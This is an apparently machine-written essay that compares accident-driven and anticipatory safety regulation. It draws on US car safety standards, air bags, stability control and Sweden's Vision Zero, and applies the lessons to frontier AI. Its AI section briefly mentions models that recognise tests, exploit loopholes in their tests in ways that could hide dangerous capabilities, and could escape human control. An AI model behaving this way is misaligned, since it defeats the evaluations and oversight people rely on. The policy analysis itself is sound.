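# Reactive and anticipatory safety regimes for AI, judged by the record of road safety policy

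## Reacting to accidents and anticipating them

A safety regime is the set of rules, tests and duties a society uses to try to keep a dangerous technology from hurting people. In a reactive regime, accidents trigger and shape the safeguards. For example, officials study car crashes and then write a rule. In an anticipatory regime, rules require safeguards against foreseeable harm before it occurs. Governments have used both for road traffic, and are now deciding how far to rely on each for artificial intelligence (AI).

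Deciding when to regulate AI is hard because AI changes faster than evidence about it accumulates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people open to serious harm. Which works better is partly an empirical question, and road traffic is one of the few fields with enough history to study it.

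Cars have been killing people for more than a century. The International Transport Forum's *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016) estimates that in the mid-2010s road crashes killed about 1.25 million people a year worldwide and injured up to 50 million. In most highly motorised countries, road deaths rose almost without interruption from about 1945 to about 1970 (Elvik, 2017, *Can evolutionary theory explain the slow development of knowledge*). Between 2000 and 2014, 32 mostly rich countries that pool their crash data cut deaths by 42 percent. Crash records are good compared with those for most hazards. In Sweden, for example, police and emergency hospitals both report road injuries to a single national database.

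Researchers often look to other industries for precedents for AI rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* lists nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance among the models they use. Unlike most of those industries, road traffic shows two safety philosophies applied to the same technology in comparable countries. American vehicle standards grew largely out of crash data. Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, a policy that aims to eliminate traffic deaths and serious injuries and requires road authorities and carmakers to design for the mistakes drivers will make.

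### Trigger, evidence and burden of proof

Regimes differ in what triggers a rule, in the evidence the rule needs, and in who has to prove what.

The American manual on traffic signs contains an almost purely reactive trigger. Under the 2009 edition, which Elvik quotes, engineers should consider a stop or yield sign where crash records show five or more crashes from failure to give way within three years, or three or more within two. A junction does not qualify on this ground until the crashes have happened. An anticipatory trigger is a feature of the road that could produce a deadly crash, whether or not one has occurred. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, proposed rating each road by its roadsides, lane separation, intersections and unprotected users, and comparing the rating with the speed of the traffic. They presented this as an alternative to finding problems through accidents.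 On their scale, a junction where cars can hit each other side-on at 80 km/h fails even before any crash, because the safe speed there is about 50 km/h.

The evidence for a reactive rule is the accident record, which is easier to misread than it looks. A junction that has just had three unusually bad years will probably have three more ordinary ones next, sign or no sign. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Elvik illustrates it with 142 drivers at a South African transport company, whose accidents a 1971 book had tracked over two periods. The book's authors credited sudden improvements to disciplinary action. Elvik instead predicted each driver's second-period accidents from the first period alone:

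expected accidents = (m/v) × m + (1 − m/v) × x

Here m is the average number of accidents per driver (1.141), v is the variance (1.346), and x is the driver's own count. The formula moves each driver's expected count most of the way from x to the average. After a small correction for the fall in the total, it gives 47.8 accidents for the 52 drivers who had had none, and they went on to have 47. For the 26 drivers who had had two accidents each, it gives a drop from 52 to 31.4, and the actual drop was to 27, which leaves little of the improvement to attribute to discipline.

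The same error made "black spot" treatment, in which engineers fix places where crashes cluster, seem more effective than it was. Injury accidents fell by 55 percent after treatment in evaluations with no statistical controls, but Elvik finds no effect in those that controlled for regression to the mean, long-term trends and the migration of accidents to nearby places. The fault lies in how engineers used the accident record. Better methods exist, but a regime that learns from accidents depends on somebody using them.

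Anticipatory rules need a different kind of evidence. Regulators must know how harm occurs and forecast how people will behave under the new design. Forecasts can also be wrong. In a 1970 book, the Swedes Gunnarsson and Lindström set out principles for safe towns, including keeping pedestrians apart from cars and through traffic off local streets. Scandinavian countries wrote the principles into their design standards, although the book cited only twenty references and documented hardly any effects. Elvik later checked the principles against accident data from 16 districts of Oslo. Districts without through traffic had about half as many accidents to pedestrians and cyclists on local roads as otherwise similar districts. Separate paths for walking and cycling showed no detectable benefit, though with so few districts the estimate is very imprecise.

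Nobody can write a specific safeguard against a harm that nobody has thought of. IRGC's *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) calls this a threshold challenge for this kind of rule. It mentions one general remedy, requiring companies to carry liability insurance or post a bond so that money is available whatever goes wrong. Lodge (2009) pairs anticipation with resilience, the capacity to cope with a disaster and its aftermath. Governments have to decide how much of each to pay for.

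A reactive regime leaves a product on the market until victims or officials can show a pattern of harm, while an anticipatory regime places a burden of proof on the maker before anyone uses the product. American car law separates the burden of justifying a rule from the burden of showing compliance with it. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may sell a new vehicle that fails the safety standards in force when it was made, and the manufacturer must certify that the vehicle meets them. But somebody first has to make the case for each standard, and that case has usually rested on past deaths.

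Lawyers have an older pair of terms, *ex ante* and *ex post*, for controls that apply before a harmful act and consequences that follow it. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* gives corrective taxes as an example of *ex ante* controls and court-awarded damages as an example of *ex post* consequences, and argues that the timing would make no difference in a world of perfect information, fully rational people and complete credit and insurance markets. These terms describe when a rule applies, whereas "reactive" and "anticipatory" describe what prompted it. A speed limit that a town introduces after a child's death is therefore both *ex ante* and reactive.

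### A difference of degree

Most actual rules combine reaction and anticipation. In February 2008 the United States enacted a law on rear visibility. School Transportation News reports that it is named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old whose father accidentally killed him while backing into the family driveway. According to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2014), reversing drivers were killing about 210 people and injuring 15,000 in an average year. Since May 2018, the agency's rule has required almost every new vehicle under 10,000 pounds to give the driver a view of a 10-by-20-foot zone directly behind it. Deaths prompted the rule, and full compliance came about ten years after the law, but a car built in 2019 had the safeguard before it had hurt anyone.

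Vision Zero also has a reactive component. One of the ethical rules that Tingvall and Haworth list for road authorities and carmakers is that after every death or serious injury, "necessary steps must be taken to avoid a similar event". Since 1997 Swedish investigators have studied every fatal road crash in depth, according to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Data Collection*. Specialists in vehicle mechanics, road design, traffic engineering and behavioural science reconstruct what happened before, during and after the crash, and road crews often put up a guard rail or clear trees soon afterwards. The studies also quantified a suspected problem, finding that about a quarter of the drivers involved were under the influence of alcohol or drugs. This strengthened the case for ignition locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the car. The agency's *OLA a systematic collaboration for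 safer road traffic* describes a related procedure in which the organisations concerned review the facts of a problem together, look for feasible solutions, and then sign and publish action plans.

The Swedish practice still differs from the American sign rule because a single death in Sweden is enough to start an inquiry, and investigators ask both why the crash happened and why it was severe enough to kill. When assessing a rule, it therefore helps to ask how much harm had to occur before it was adopted and how far its protection extends beyond the cases that prompted it.

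### Three meanings of Vision Zero

People use the name Vision Zero for a moral claim, a goal and a design method. Evidence bears on each differently, but people often treat them as one when they argue about whether Vision Zero "works".

Tingvall and Haworth state the moral claim that "it can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" while using the road system. The Swedish Transport Administration, in *This is Vision Zero*, presents this view as ordinary, writing that in rail, shipping, aviation and the workplace it goes without saying that accidents should not kill. Death counts cannot confirm or refute the claim, which is a matter for ethical argument, but statistics can show the costs and results of acting on it.

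The goal is a traffic system in which nobody dies or suffers serious injury. Tingvall and Haworth write that zero "is not a target to be achieved by a certain date". In practice, dated interim targets guide the work. Sweden aimed to halve road deaths between 2007 and 2020, to at most 220 a year, and to cut serious injuries by a quarter. According to the International Transport Forum, officials and other interested parties review the figures each year, along with indicators of road safety conditions. The goal of zero should be judged by whether an agency that has it plans and spends differently from one that doesn't. A missed interim target may reflect too little money or an unrealistic deadline, so it is weak evidence of whether the engineering was sound.

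The design method, called the Safe System, starts from injury tolerance, the crash force a human body can take without death or lasting serious injury. Designers then match speeds, roads and vehicles to that limit. Researchers can test this part fairly directly by comparing crashes on treated and untreated roads. It is also separable from the rest. The Netherlands arrived at a similar method in the 1990s under the name Sustainable Safety, and a government that rejected the moral claim could build the same barriers because their benefits exceeded their costs. A city can also announce a goal of zero deaths but rebuild very few streets.

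### Frontier models and the harms they can cause

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Engineers train it on data rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers feed vast quantities of text, images and other data into a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. For weeks or months, an algorithm running on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they want, and connect it to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser or a tool for running code. A combined system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision is called an agent.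 Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but other businesses can build products on top of it, so the system designers include the companies that deploy a model as well as the one that trained it.

A carmaker can take a brake apart and measure it, but nobody can yet predict everything an AI model will do by examining its weights. Test results are also an unreliable guide to how a model will behave in use, partly because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Recalling a model can also be harder than recalling a car, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot retrieve weights it has published for anyone to download.

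Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. For a choice between reacting and anticipating, what matters more is how often a harm occurs and whether a society can recover from it. (For the person who dies, a road death is as final as any other. The sorting concerns what is left for everyone else.)

Some AI harms resemble car crashes because each case hurts a limited number of people and the cases are frequent enough to study. Models invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice, and criminals use them for fraud and for fake intimate images. But the records of these harms are much poorer than those for roads. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance (2026)* found that outsiders had detected 95 percent of the incidents it examined. The study reasonably takes this as a sign that oversight is largely reactive,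 although a company that watches its own product closely will also find many faults only after the fact. Counting errors is also not enough to judge how safe a system is. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)*, which draws lessons for AI from car safety and other fields (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), points out that better object recognition also improves surveillance, so a more reliable system can do more harm.

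Rare and large harms are those that a society could survive and repair but would see too seldom for useful statistics. Examples include a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid and a contained attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. Much of the evidence about such harms has to come from tests and from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards, without waiting for an attack, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) nevertheless reports that many researchers expect stricter and costlier rules to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near misses. An incident that helps in this way is usually called a warning shot, meaning a limited AI failure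 that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

Irreversible harms include the worst forms of what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such an outcome would be a catastrophic harm, meaning one so large or lasting that a society cannot repair it or withstand a repetition. Some writers argue that there would be no second chance to apply what was learned.

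Real cases will not always fit into one class. An engineered disease might die out in one city or spread across the world. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, even if every misuse that follows is small. The same fault can also cause problems of different sizes. A model that finds loopholes in its tests may cause only a misleading score today, but the same behavior could hide a dangerous capability until the model is in use.

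## How American car safety rules grew out of crashes

The United States had no national safety standards for cars until the late 1960s. Deaths among people in cars, pickup trucks and vans rose from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the safety agency NHTSA.

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety features they already knew how to build. Nader also criticised the government for tolerating cars that were safe only if the driver never made a mistake. Swedish officials turned that complaint into policy thirty years later. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set standards for all new vehicles, provided that each standard was practicable, met a need for safety and was stated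 in objective terms.

The first standards took effect in 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists some early requirements. Carmakers had to provide a belt for everyone in the car, pad the dashboard, and fit a dual braking system, a windshield that resisted penetration and a steering column that absorbed energy in a crash. Officials could move fast because they were mostly making existing safety measures compulsory. Carmakers had already improved their door locks under voluntary industry standards, for instance, and the government then wrote those standards into its own.

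### From a pattern of deaths to a rule

Later standards have usually gone through a longer process. Deaths accumulate until analysts find a pattern in the crash records. Engineers develop a remedy and somebody tests it, ideally on real roads. NHTSA proposes a standard, carmakers and safety groups contest it, and the final rule applies to a growing share of new cars over several years. The protection then spreads only as fast as people replace their old cars.

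Crash records were patchy at first. Researchers had a file of crash injuries from the 1950s and 1960s, and in-depth investigations that began in 1967. In 1975 NHTSA started the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a database of every fatal crash in the country, and began using crash data to check whether its standards worked. By the time of Kahane's study, the agency had published 82 of these evaluations. Some results were disappointing. According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact*, NHTSA found that antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths.

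### Air bags

Inventors conceived the air bag in the 1950s, and engineers were testing prototypes by the early 1960s. Few Americans wore seat belts, so in 1969 federal officials announced that they were considering requiring protection that worked without any action by the occupant. They proposed a rule in 1970, to take effect in January 1972. Successive administrations postponed or cancelled it several times. Kahane attributes this to changes in the required test, rival proposals, the risk to children and to people sitting too close to the air bag, and a lack of support from industry and the public.

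Meanwhile, the public bought only 10,281 large General Motors cars with air bags in the 1974 and 1975 model years, and no new car offered them from 1976 to 1983. NHTSA therefore had very little road experience to learn from, so it relied on forecasts. In 1977 it predicted that air bags would cut the risk of death by 40 percent and save 9,000 lives a year. Its analysts had assumed that air bags would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes at up to 35 mph, because the bags protected dummies in barrier crashes at that speed.

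Better crash data brought the forecast down. Before the final rule of 1984, two analysts separately reviewed about 800 deaths of unbelted people in front seats. They concluded that an air bag would probably not have helped in 72 to 77 percent of cases, because the victims had hit the side of the car, been thrown out or died in some other way that a frontal bag could not prevent. NHTSA halved its forecast, to a 20 percent reduction. But in four evaluations between 1992 and 2001, the agency found that air bags cut drivers' overall risk of death by only 11 or 12 percent.

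Carmakers could also meet the 1984 rule without air bags, by installing seat belts that moved into place automatically. In the first two years, more than 90 percent of complying cars had these belts instead of air bags. But buyers preferred air bags, and by the 1997 model year every new car had them for both the driver and the front passenger, a year before they became compulsory.

Air bags then began to kill people. To stop an unbelted adult in a 30 mph crash, a bag had to inflate within about 50 milliseconds, and many early ones burst out at 200 mph or more. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 29 infants in rear-facing seats and 162 other children, often in survivable crashes. The danger had come up in the debates of the 1970s, and the agency had foreseen it in general terms, but it changed the design rules only after deaths. Its approval test still favored forceful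 bags. In 1997 the agency allowed a different test that made gentler bags possible, and between 2003 and 2006 it phased in bags that stay off or inflate softly when a child is in the seat.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels, and may reduce engine power, to bring it back on course. Kahane says Mercedes-Benz offered the system on some luxury cars in the 1997 model year, but researchers for American insurers date its introduction to 1995 models.

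Unlike air bags, it was on the market while regulators were considering it, which gave them a natural experiment. Kahane describes how NHTSA compared the last model years of a car without the system with the first model years that had it. Its analysts counted fatal crashes that began with a rollover, and set them against fatal crashes in which the driver was not at fault and the road was dry, where stability control should make little difference. For cars, the comparison in the latest analysis came out as follows:

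without stability control: 353 rollovers / 1,437 comparison crashes = 0.246

with stability control: 98 rollovers / 986 comparison crashes = 0.099

The ratio fell by 60 percent. For pickup trucks, vans and sport utility vehicles it fell by 74 percent.

Good evidence for stability control existed long before most buyers had it. In 2004, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, estimated that it made a fatal single-vehicle crash 56 percent less likely. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that only 7.4 percent of vehicles sold in 2003 had it. In April 2007, NHTSA issued a rule requiring it in all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year.

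| Stage | Frontal air bags | Electronic stability control |
|---|---|---|
| First sold to the public in the United States | 1974 models | 1997 models |
| First federal proposal | 1970 | 2006 |
| Rule that lasted | 1984 | 2007 |
| In all new cars | 1997 models | 2012 models |
| In about 95 percent of cars on the road | 2012 | 2029 (forecast) |

Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) explains that the forecast of 2029 comes from insurers' data and includes vehicles for which stability control was only an option. The share of vehicles that have it will therefore be somewhat lower. Air bags were also slow to reach every car. Carnegie Mellon University's *Driver Warning Technologies and Partial Vehicle Automation* (2021) estimates that 13 percent of the vehicles on American roads still had none in 2010.

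The two histories suggest that the quality of evidence greatly affected how quickly each rule was made. Stability control became a federal requirement about ten years after it first went on sale, partly because voluntary sales had produced the data. Officials and carmakers argued about air bags for fifteen years while hardly anyone was using them. Cost and politics also differed, so evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

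### Recalls

A new standard does nothing for cars already on the road, which are repaired mainly through recalls. The 1966 act required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, and since 1974 manufacturers have also had to fix them for free. A recall usually begins with complaints, crashes or a company's own tests. NHTSA can investigate, and it can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses to act.

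The largest American recall eventually covered about 67 million air bags with inflators made by the Japanese company Takata. The inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. The chemical that inflated the bags deteriorated over years of heat and humidity, so a test on a new car could easily miss the fault.

Recalls work only if owners bring their cars in. Recalls between 2010 and 2014 led to repairs on 67 percent of the affected vehicles. The recall power also covers only defects and breaches of the standards in force when the car was built. A 1990 car without stability control is more dangerous than a new one, but it isn't defective, and its maker has no duty to add the system.

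### How many lives the equipment saved

Kahane's study is the most thorough attempt to add up the results. It covers cars and light trucks from 1960 to 2012 and estimates how many more people would have died if vehicles had kept the equipment of about 1960 and nobody had worn a seat belt.

Kahane explains the method with 1,000 imaginary drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. NHTSA's evaluations found that energy-absorbing steering columns cut such deaths by 12.1 percent, that lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remainder by 42 percent, and that air bags cut what was left by 25.3 percent:

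1,000 × (1 − 0.121) = 879

879 × (1 − 0.42) = 510

510 × (1 − 0.253) = 381

Kahane's actual calculation runs in the opposite direction. The crash database might contain 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in 1999 cars with all three protections. Kahane estimates that deaths would rise to 510 without the air bags, to 879 without the belts as well, and back to 1,000 without the steering columns either. The equipment therefore saved 619 drivers, the difference between 1,000 and 381. Removing the technologies in another order would give the same total but could change how many of the saved lives are attributed to each one.

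Kahane estimated the number of lives saved in each year from 1960 to 2012, extending the model to cover the years before the database began. The total was 613,501. The annual figure rose from 115 in 1960, when few people used even a lap belt, to 27,621 in 2012. In 2012, 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks, and an estimated 49,214 would have died without the safety equipment.

Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, or 54 percent. Most of that benefit came long after the government required carmakers to install them. In surveys from 1983 and 1984, only 14 percent of people were wearing ordinary manual belts. States then began to pass laws requiring people to wear them, and the number of lives saved each year by all the technologies together rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988. This was the steepest rise in the whole period, and it happened mainly because more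 people used equipment already in their cars.

NHTSA has made a separate estimate for stability control. In NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), the formula is:

lives saved = F × E / (1 − E)

F is the number of people who died in single-vehicle crashes in vehicles with stability control, and E is the proportion of such deaths that the system prevents. In 2015, 1,411 people died in such crashes in cars, where the system was 37.8 percent effective, which gives 857 lives saved. Adding light trucks brings the year's figure to 1,949, and the total for 2011 to 2015 is 7,024. That total is probably too low, because the agency left out all models on which the system was optional and all crashes between vehicles.

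Both estimates are hypothetical. In a shorter paper on the same study, Kahane calls the inference "a leap of faith" because nobody can name the people who survived because of a device. The calculation also assumes that people would have driven as much, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars. Kahane points out that if annual deaths had climbed towards 61,000, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have prevented some of those deaths.

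Driving also became safer for reasons other than better equipment. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. The risk that depends on the vehicle fell to 44 percent of its 1960 level, and the risk from other factors fell to 43 percent. Multiplying the two gives the 19 percent of the 1960 death rate that remained. The other factors included better roads, laws against drunk driving, faster medical care and a smaller share of young drivers.

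Kahane's total of 613,501 includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers installed before a standard required it, and by some that no standard ever required, such as devices that tighten a seat belt at the start of a crash. The total therefore does not measure the effect of regulation either. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards), estimate that safety technology saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019, and attribute 552,174 of them, or 64 percent, to the standards. NHTSA's announcement of the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.

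The split depends on a debatable assumption. If 30 percent of new cars already had a device shortly before NHTSA proposed to require it, Simons and colleagues treat 30 percent as voluntary in every later year and credit everything above that to the rule. This gives regulation too much credit when a device was already spreading quickly, as stability control was. But companies may also install equipment early because they expect a rule, and the method counts that as voluntary. Published crash-test ratings further blur the line between voluntary and required changes. IIHS began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond the federal standards. The law doesn't require carmakers to respond to a rating, but those that do aren't acting entirely on their own initiative. The 64 percent is best treated as a rough estimate.

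### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the early standards had saved no lives overall. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he considered most secure, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His explanation was that drivers respond to incentives, so they may drive faster or pay less attention if a crash is less likely to hurt them. Peltzman concluded that this extra risk-taking killed more pedestrians and other people outside the car, and that these deaths offset the gains for those inside.

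Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) pointed to several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some riskier driving in national data over time, but the direct benefits of the equipment appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

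Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found enough offsetting behavior by drivers to weaken the effect of regulation on total deaths, although their estimate was imprecise and depended on the form of the equation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) objected that most earlier tests used national or state totals, which can hide differences between drivers. Using data on individual drivers, they found no significant effect of air bags and antilock brakes on collisions or injuries, and suggested that people had used the added safety to travel faster. Racing drivers may offset safety improvements completely. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers are paid to turn any margin of safety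 into speed, so this result is weak evidence about commuters.

One reason for the early disagreement is that Peltzman was looking for a small effect. In Kahane's figures, safety equipment prevented only about 3 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1970 and 7 percent in 1974, because most cars on the road were still old and few people wore belts. A change of that size is hard to detect in national death rates, which also changed with the number of young drivers, the price of fuel and the new 55 mph speed limit.

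Kahane's total cannot show whether drivers offset the safety gains by taking more risks, because it assumes that driving habits stayed the same. The stability control data are more useful because they measure how often drivers got into fatal crashes as well as whether they survived them. If the system had made drivers reckless enough to cancel its benefits, they should have caused more crashes. Instead, the fatal multi-vehicle crashes for which they were at fault fell by 16 percent relative to the comparison group, and fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists did not change significantly. Drivers probably do offset part of the gain from some devices, but a full offset across all the equipment looks very unlikely.

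### What the rules achieved and what the delays cost

The benefits were much larger than the costs. Simons and colleagues estimate that the average 2019 car carried $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965. Over 52 years, the equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry it cost about $1 trillion. It prevented $3.7 trillion in economic losses, such as medical bills, damaged property and lost work, without putting any value on life itself. These figures include voluntary equipment, but the part Simons and colleagues attribute to regulation also paid for itself several times over.

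Many people nevertheless died while known safety technology was still spreading to more vehicles. Consumer Reports estimated in *Lives expected to be saved by equipping existing auto safety technologies* that technology already on sale would save between 16,800 and 20,500 lives a year if every car and light truck had it. At least 36,000 people were dying on American roads each year at the time.

Part of that delay comes from the time it takes to replace old cars, not from waiting for accidents. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) points out that Americans were buying about 10 million new passenger cars a year and had some 240 million registered vehicles, so a feature that was standard from its first day would still need at least 24 years to reach them all. An anticipatory regime would face the same turnover, but it could shorten the time before all new cars have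 the feature, which was about fifteen years for stability control and much longer for air bags.

Delaying a rule by one year delays every later stage of adoption by a year, so the eventual loss is about one year of the benefit from a fully equipped fleet. In 2012, more than nine in ten vehicles had air bags, which saved between 2,200 and 2,900 lives that year, depending on how one counts. The requirement was meant to begin in 1972 but took effect in 1986. At the 2012 rate, that fourteen-year delay would amount to roughly 31,000 to 41,000 lives lost.

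That figure assumes that the air bags of 1972 would have worked as well as later ones, and they might not have. Children in the 1970s often rode unrestrained in the front seat, where a forceful air bag was most dangerous to them. But so few adults wore belts that a good air bag could have saved more people. The delay gave engineers time to improve the design, but for much of that time they had almost no air bags on the road to learn from.

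## Vision Zero's refusal to trade lives for other benefits

In the 1990s some Swedish officials began to argue that the people who build and run a road system should never trade lives for other benefits. Weighing the lives lost to the air bag delay against what carmakers learned in the meantime would be such a trade.

In January 1995 Sweden's infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, asked the national road administration what its long-term target for road deaths should be. Claes Tingvall, who had just become the agency's director of traffic safety, answered zero. Tingvall recalls in a memoir, *Vision Zero: How It All Started* (2023), that the room went quiet. That evening the head of the agency said that a safety director who talked about zero would probably not last long. But the minister wanted to hear more, and when parliament voted on the policy in October 1997, every party supported it.

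Tingvall and Haworth state Vision Zero's central rule for road authorities and carmakers as "life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Tingvall took the idea from medical ethics and workplace safety. People are free to risk their own lives, but someone responsible for other people's lives does not have the same freedom. An employer may not make a factory more profitable by endangering the workers, and Tingvall thought the same principle applied to road authorities.

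The rule also changes who has to act after a mistake. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an extract from the ministry memorandum behind the bill, says that road users must follow the rules. If they fail to, through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the system designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. According to Tingvall, this sentence was so controversial that it was repeatedly cut from the drafts and restored.

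### What cost-benefit analysis does instead

Cost-benefit analysis expresses all the effects of a project in money and recommends the project if the benefits exceed the costs. To include deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money policy assigns to a reduction in risk that prevents one death on average. They often estimate it from what people would pay for a small increase in safety. If 100,000 people would each pay 120 kronor to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 12 million kronor to prevent one expected death.

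Swedish studies had arrived at almost exactly that figure. With medical care, lost production and other costs added, the memorandum gives 12.9 million kronor for a death, 2.4 million for a serious injury and 140,000 for a minor one. On this scale, preventing 93 minor injuries is worth slightly more than preventing one death. Analysts also put a price on drivers' time, so saving enough of it can also be worth more than preventing a death.

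Vision Zero rejects both exchanges. It covers only deaths and injuries from which the victim does not recover within a certain period, so no number of minor injuries can equal a death. It also makes speed depend on safety. Tingvall's example is a fast road with nothing between the two directions of traffic. The limit can be 100 km/h or more if the authority installs a barrier, but otherwise it must fall to 70, because Vision Zero does not allow the authority to keep the limit at 100 and accept the deaths.

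However, the memorandum did not abolish the old calculations. Belin and colleagues present the moral claim and the price list in the same document, say that planners can use the prices to evaluate safety measures, and leave the future role of such calculations to further discussion. Sweden's state transport research institute still objected that Vision Zero would upset the balance between different goals and waste society's resources.

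### A barrier that fails the test

An invented example shows how much the two approaches differ. Suppose a road authority values a life at $4 million and is considering a $40 million barrier that would save 8 lives.

8 × $4 million = $32 million

The barrier costs $8 million more than its benefit is worth, so the analyst drops it under a cost-benefit test. Under Vision Zero, the 8 deaths are still unacceptable, so the barrier stays on the list.

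The authority could also rebuild a junction for $10 million, which would save 5 lives at $2 million each, compared with $5 million each for the barrier. If the authority has $10 million a year, it can finish the junction in the first year and the barrier in the fifth. Starting with the barrier would finish it one year sooner but delay the junction by four years. An authority committed to Vision Zero therefore begins with the junction, as a cost-benefit analyst would.

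The analyst and the Vision Zero authority disagree once the junction is finished. The analyst recommends no more work and accepts the remaining 8 deaths so that the money can buy other things. The Vision Zero authority still has a fault to correct. It can save up for the barrier, lower the speed limit in the meantime, or look for a cheaper design, which the analyst would also approve if it cost less than $32 million. The refusal to trade lives therefore affects when the authority considers its work finished more than the order in which it does the work.

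Tingvall's statements support this reading. In 1997 he wrote that a society must always take an opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective action would bring the same safety benefit. One of the original ethical rules for road authorities was to always apply the best solution known, which the memoir explains as the most effective one that circumstances and resources allow.

In *Ethics and road safety policy*, a study for Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, Elvebakk (2005) doubts that aiming for zero makes much difference. An agency trying to cut serious accidents as far as possible may do the same things as one trying to eliminate them, since "the best one can do is one's best". But an agency that relies on cost-benefit analysis has a different aim, because it tries to cut deaths only until the next one would cost too much to prevent.

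Three philosophers, Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg, make a similar point in a review of the arguments against Vision Zero, comparing road safety with policing. Governments treat every killing as one too many, then compromise because police budgets are limited. They don't calculate an economically optimal number of killings and tell the police to aim for it. In economic policy, by contrast, governments usually compromise first, setting a target for unemployment that they think they can reach. Vision Zero moves road safety from the economic approach to the policing one, and its supporters regard any compromise as temporary.

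Vision Zero does change priorities in some cases. A measure that prevents many minor injuries moves down the list, and a speed limit that saves time but causes more deaths has to be lowered. Sweden has only partly applied this rule to speed limits. Tingvall complains that politicians still weigh travel time when they set them, which Vision Zero was supposed to forbid.

### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

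Economists made the most serious objection. If each additional life costs more to save than the last, a society that keeps spending until nobody dies on the roads will run short of money for saving lives in other ways.

In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), Elvik estimated how a hypothetical programme based on Vision Zero would affect deaths in Norway. The programme would cut road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90, but it would also make the country poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. From Norwegian data, Elvik estimated that one additional person dies for every 25 million to 317 million Norwegian kroner of lost income. At 25 million kroner per death, the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year while preventing 210 on the roads, a net increase of 1,145.

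That result depends heavily on the choice of the lowest figure. If 1,355 deaths correspond to 25 million kroner each, the lost income is about 34 billion kroner. With the highest figure, the same loss causes far fewer deaths:

34 billion / 317 million ≈ 107

The programme would then prevent about 100 more deaths than it caused. The two would be equal at around 160 million kroner per death, near the middle of Elvik's range. Elvik concludes only that one cannot rule out a net loss of life.

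Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg reject the method altogether. They argue that money spent on barriers is income for the people who build them, so the cost of a safety rule is not the same as a loss to the whole economy. They add that the link between wealth and long life is poorly understood and depends partly on how equally a country shares its income. Elvik thinks the evidence on balance favors a causal link, but concedes that no study fully meets the usual standards for proving one.

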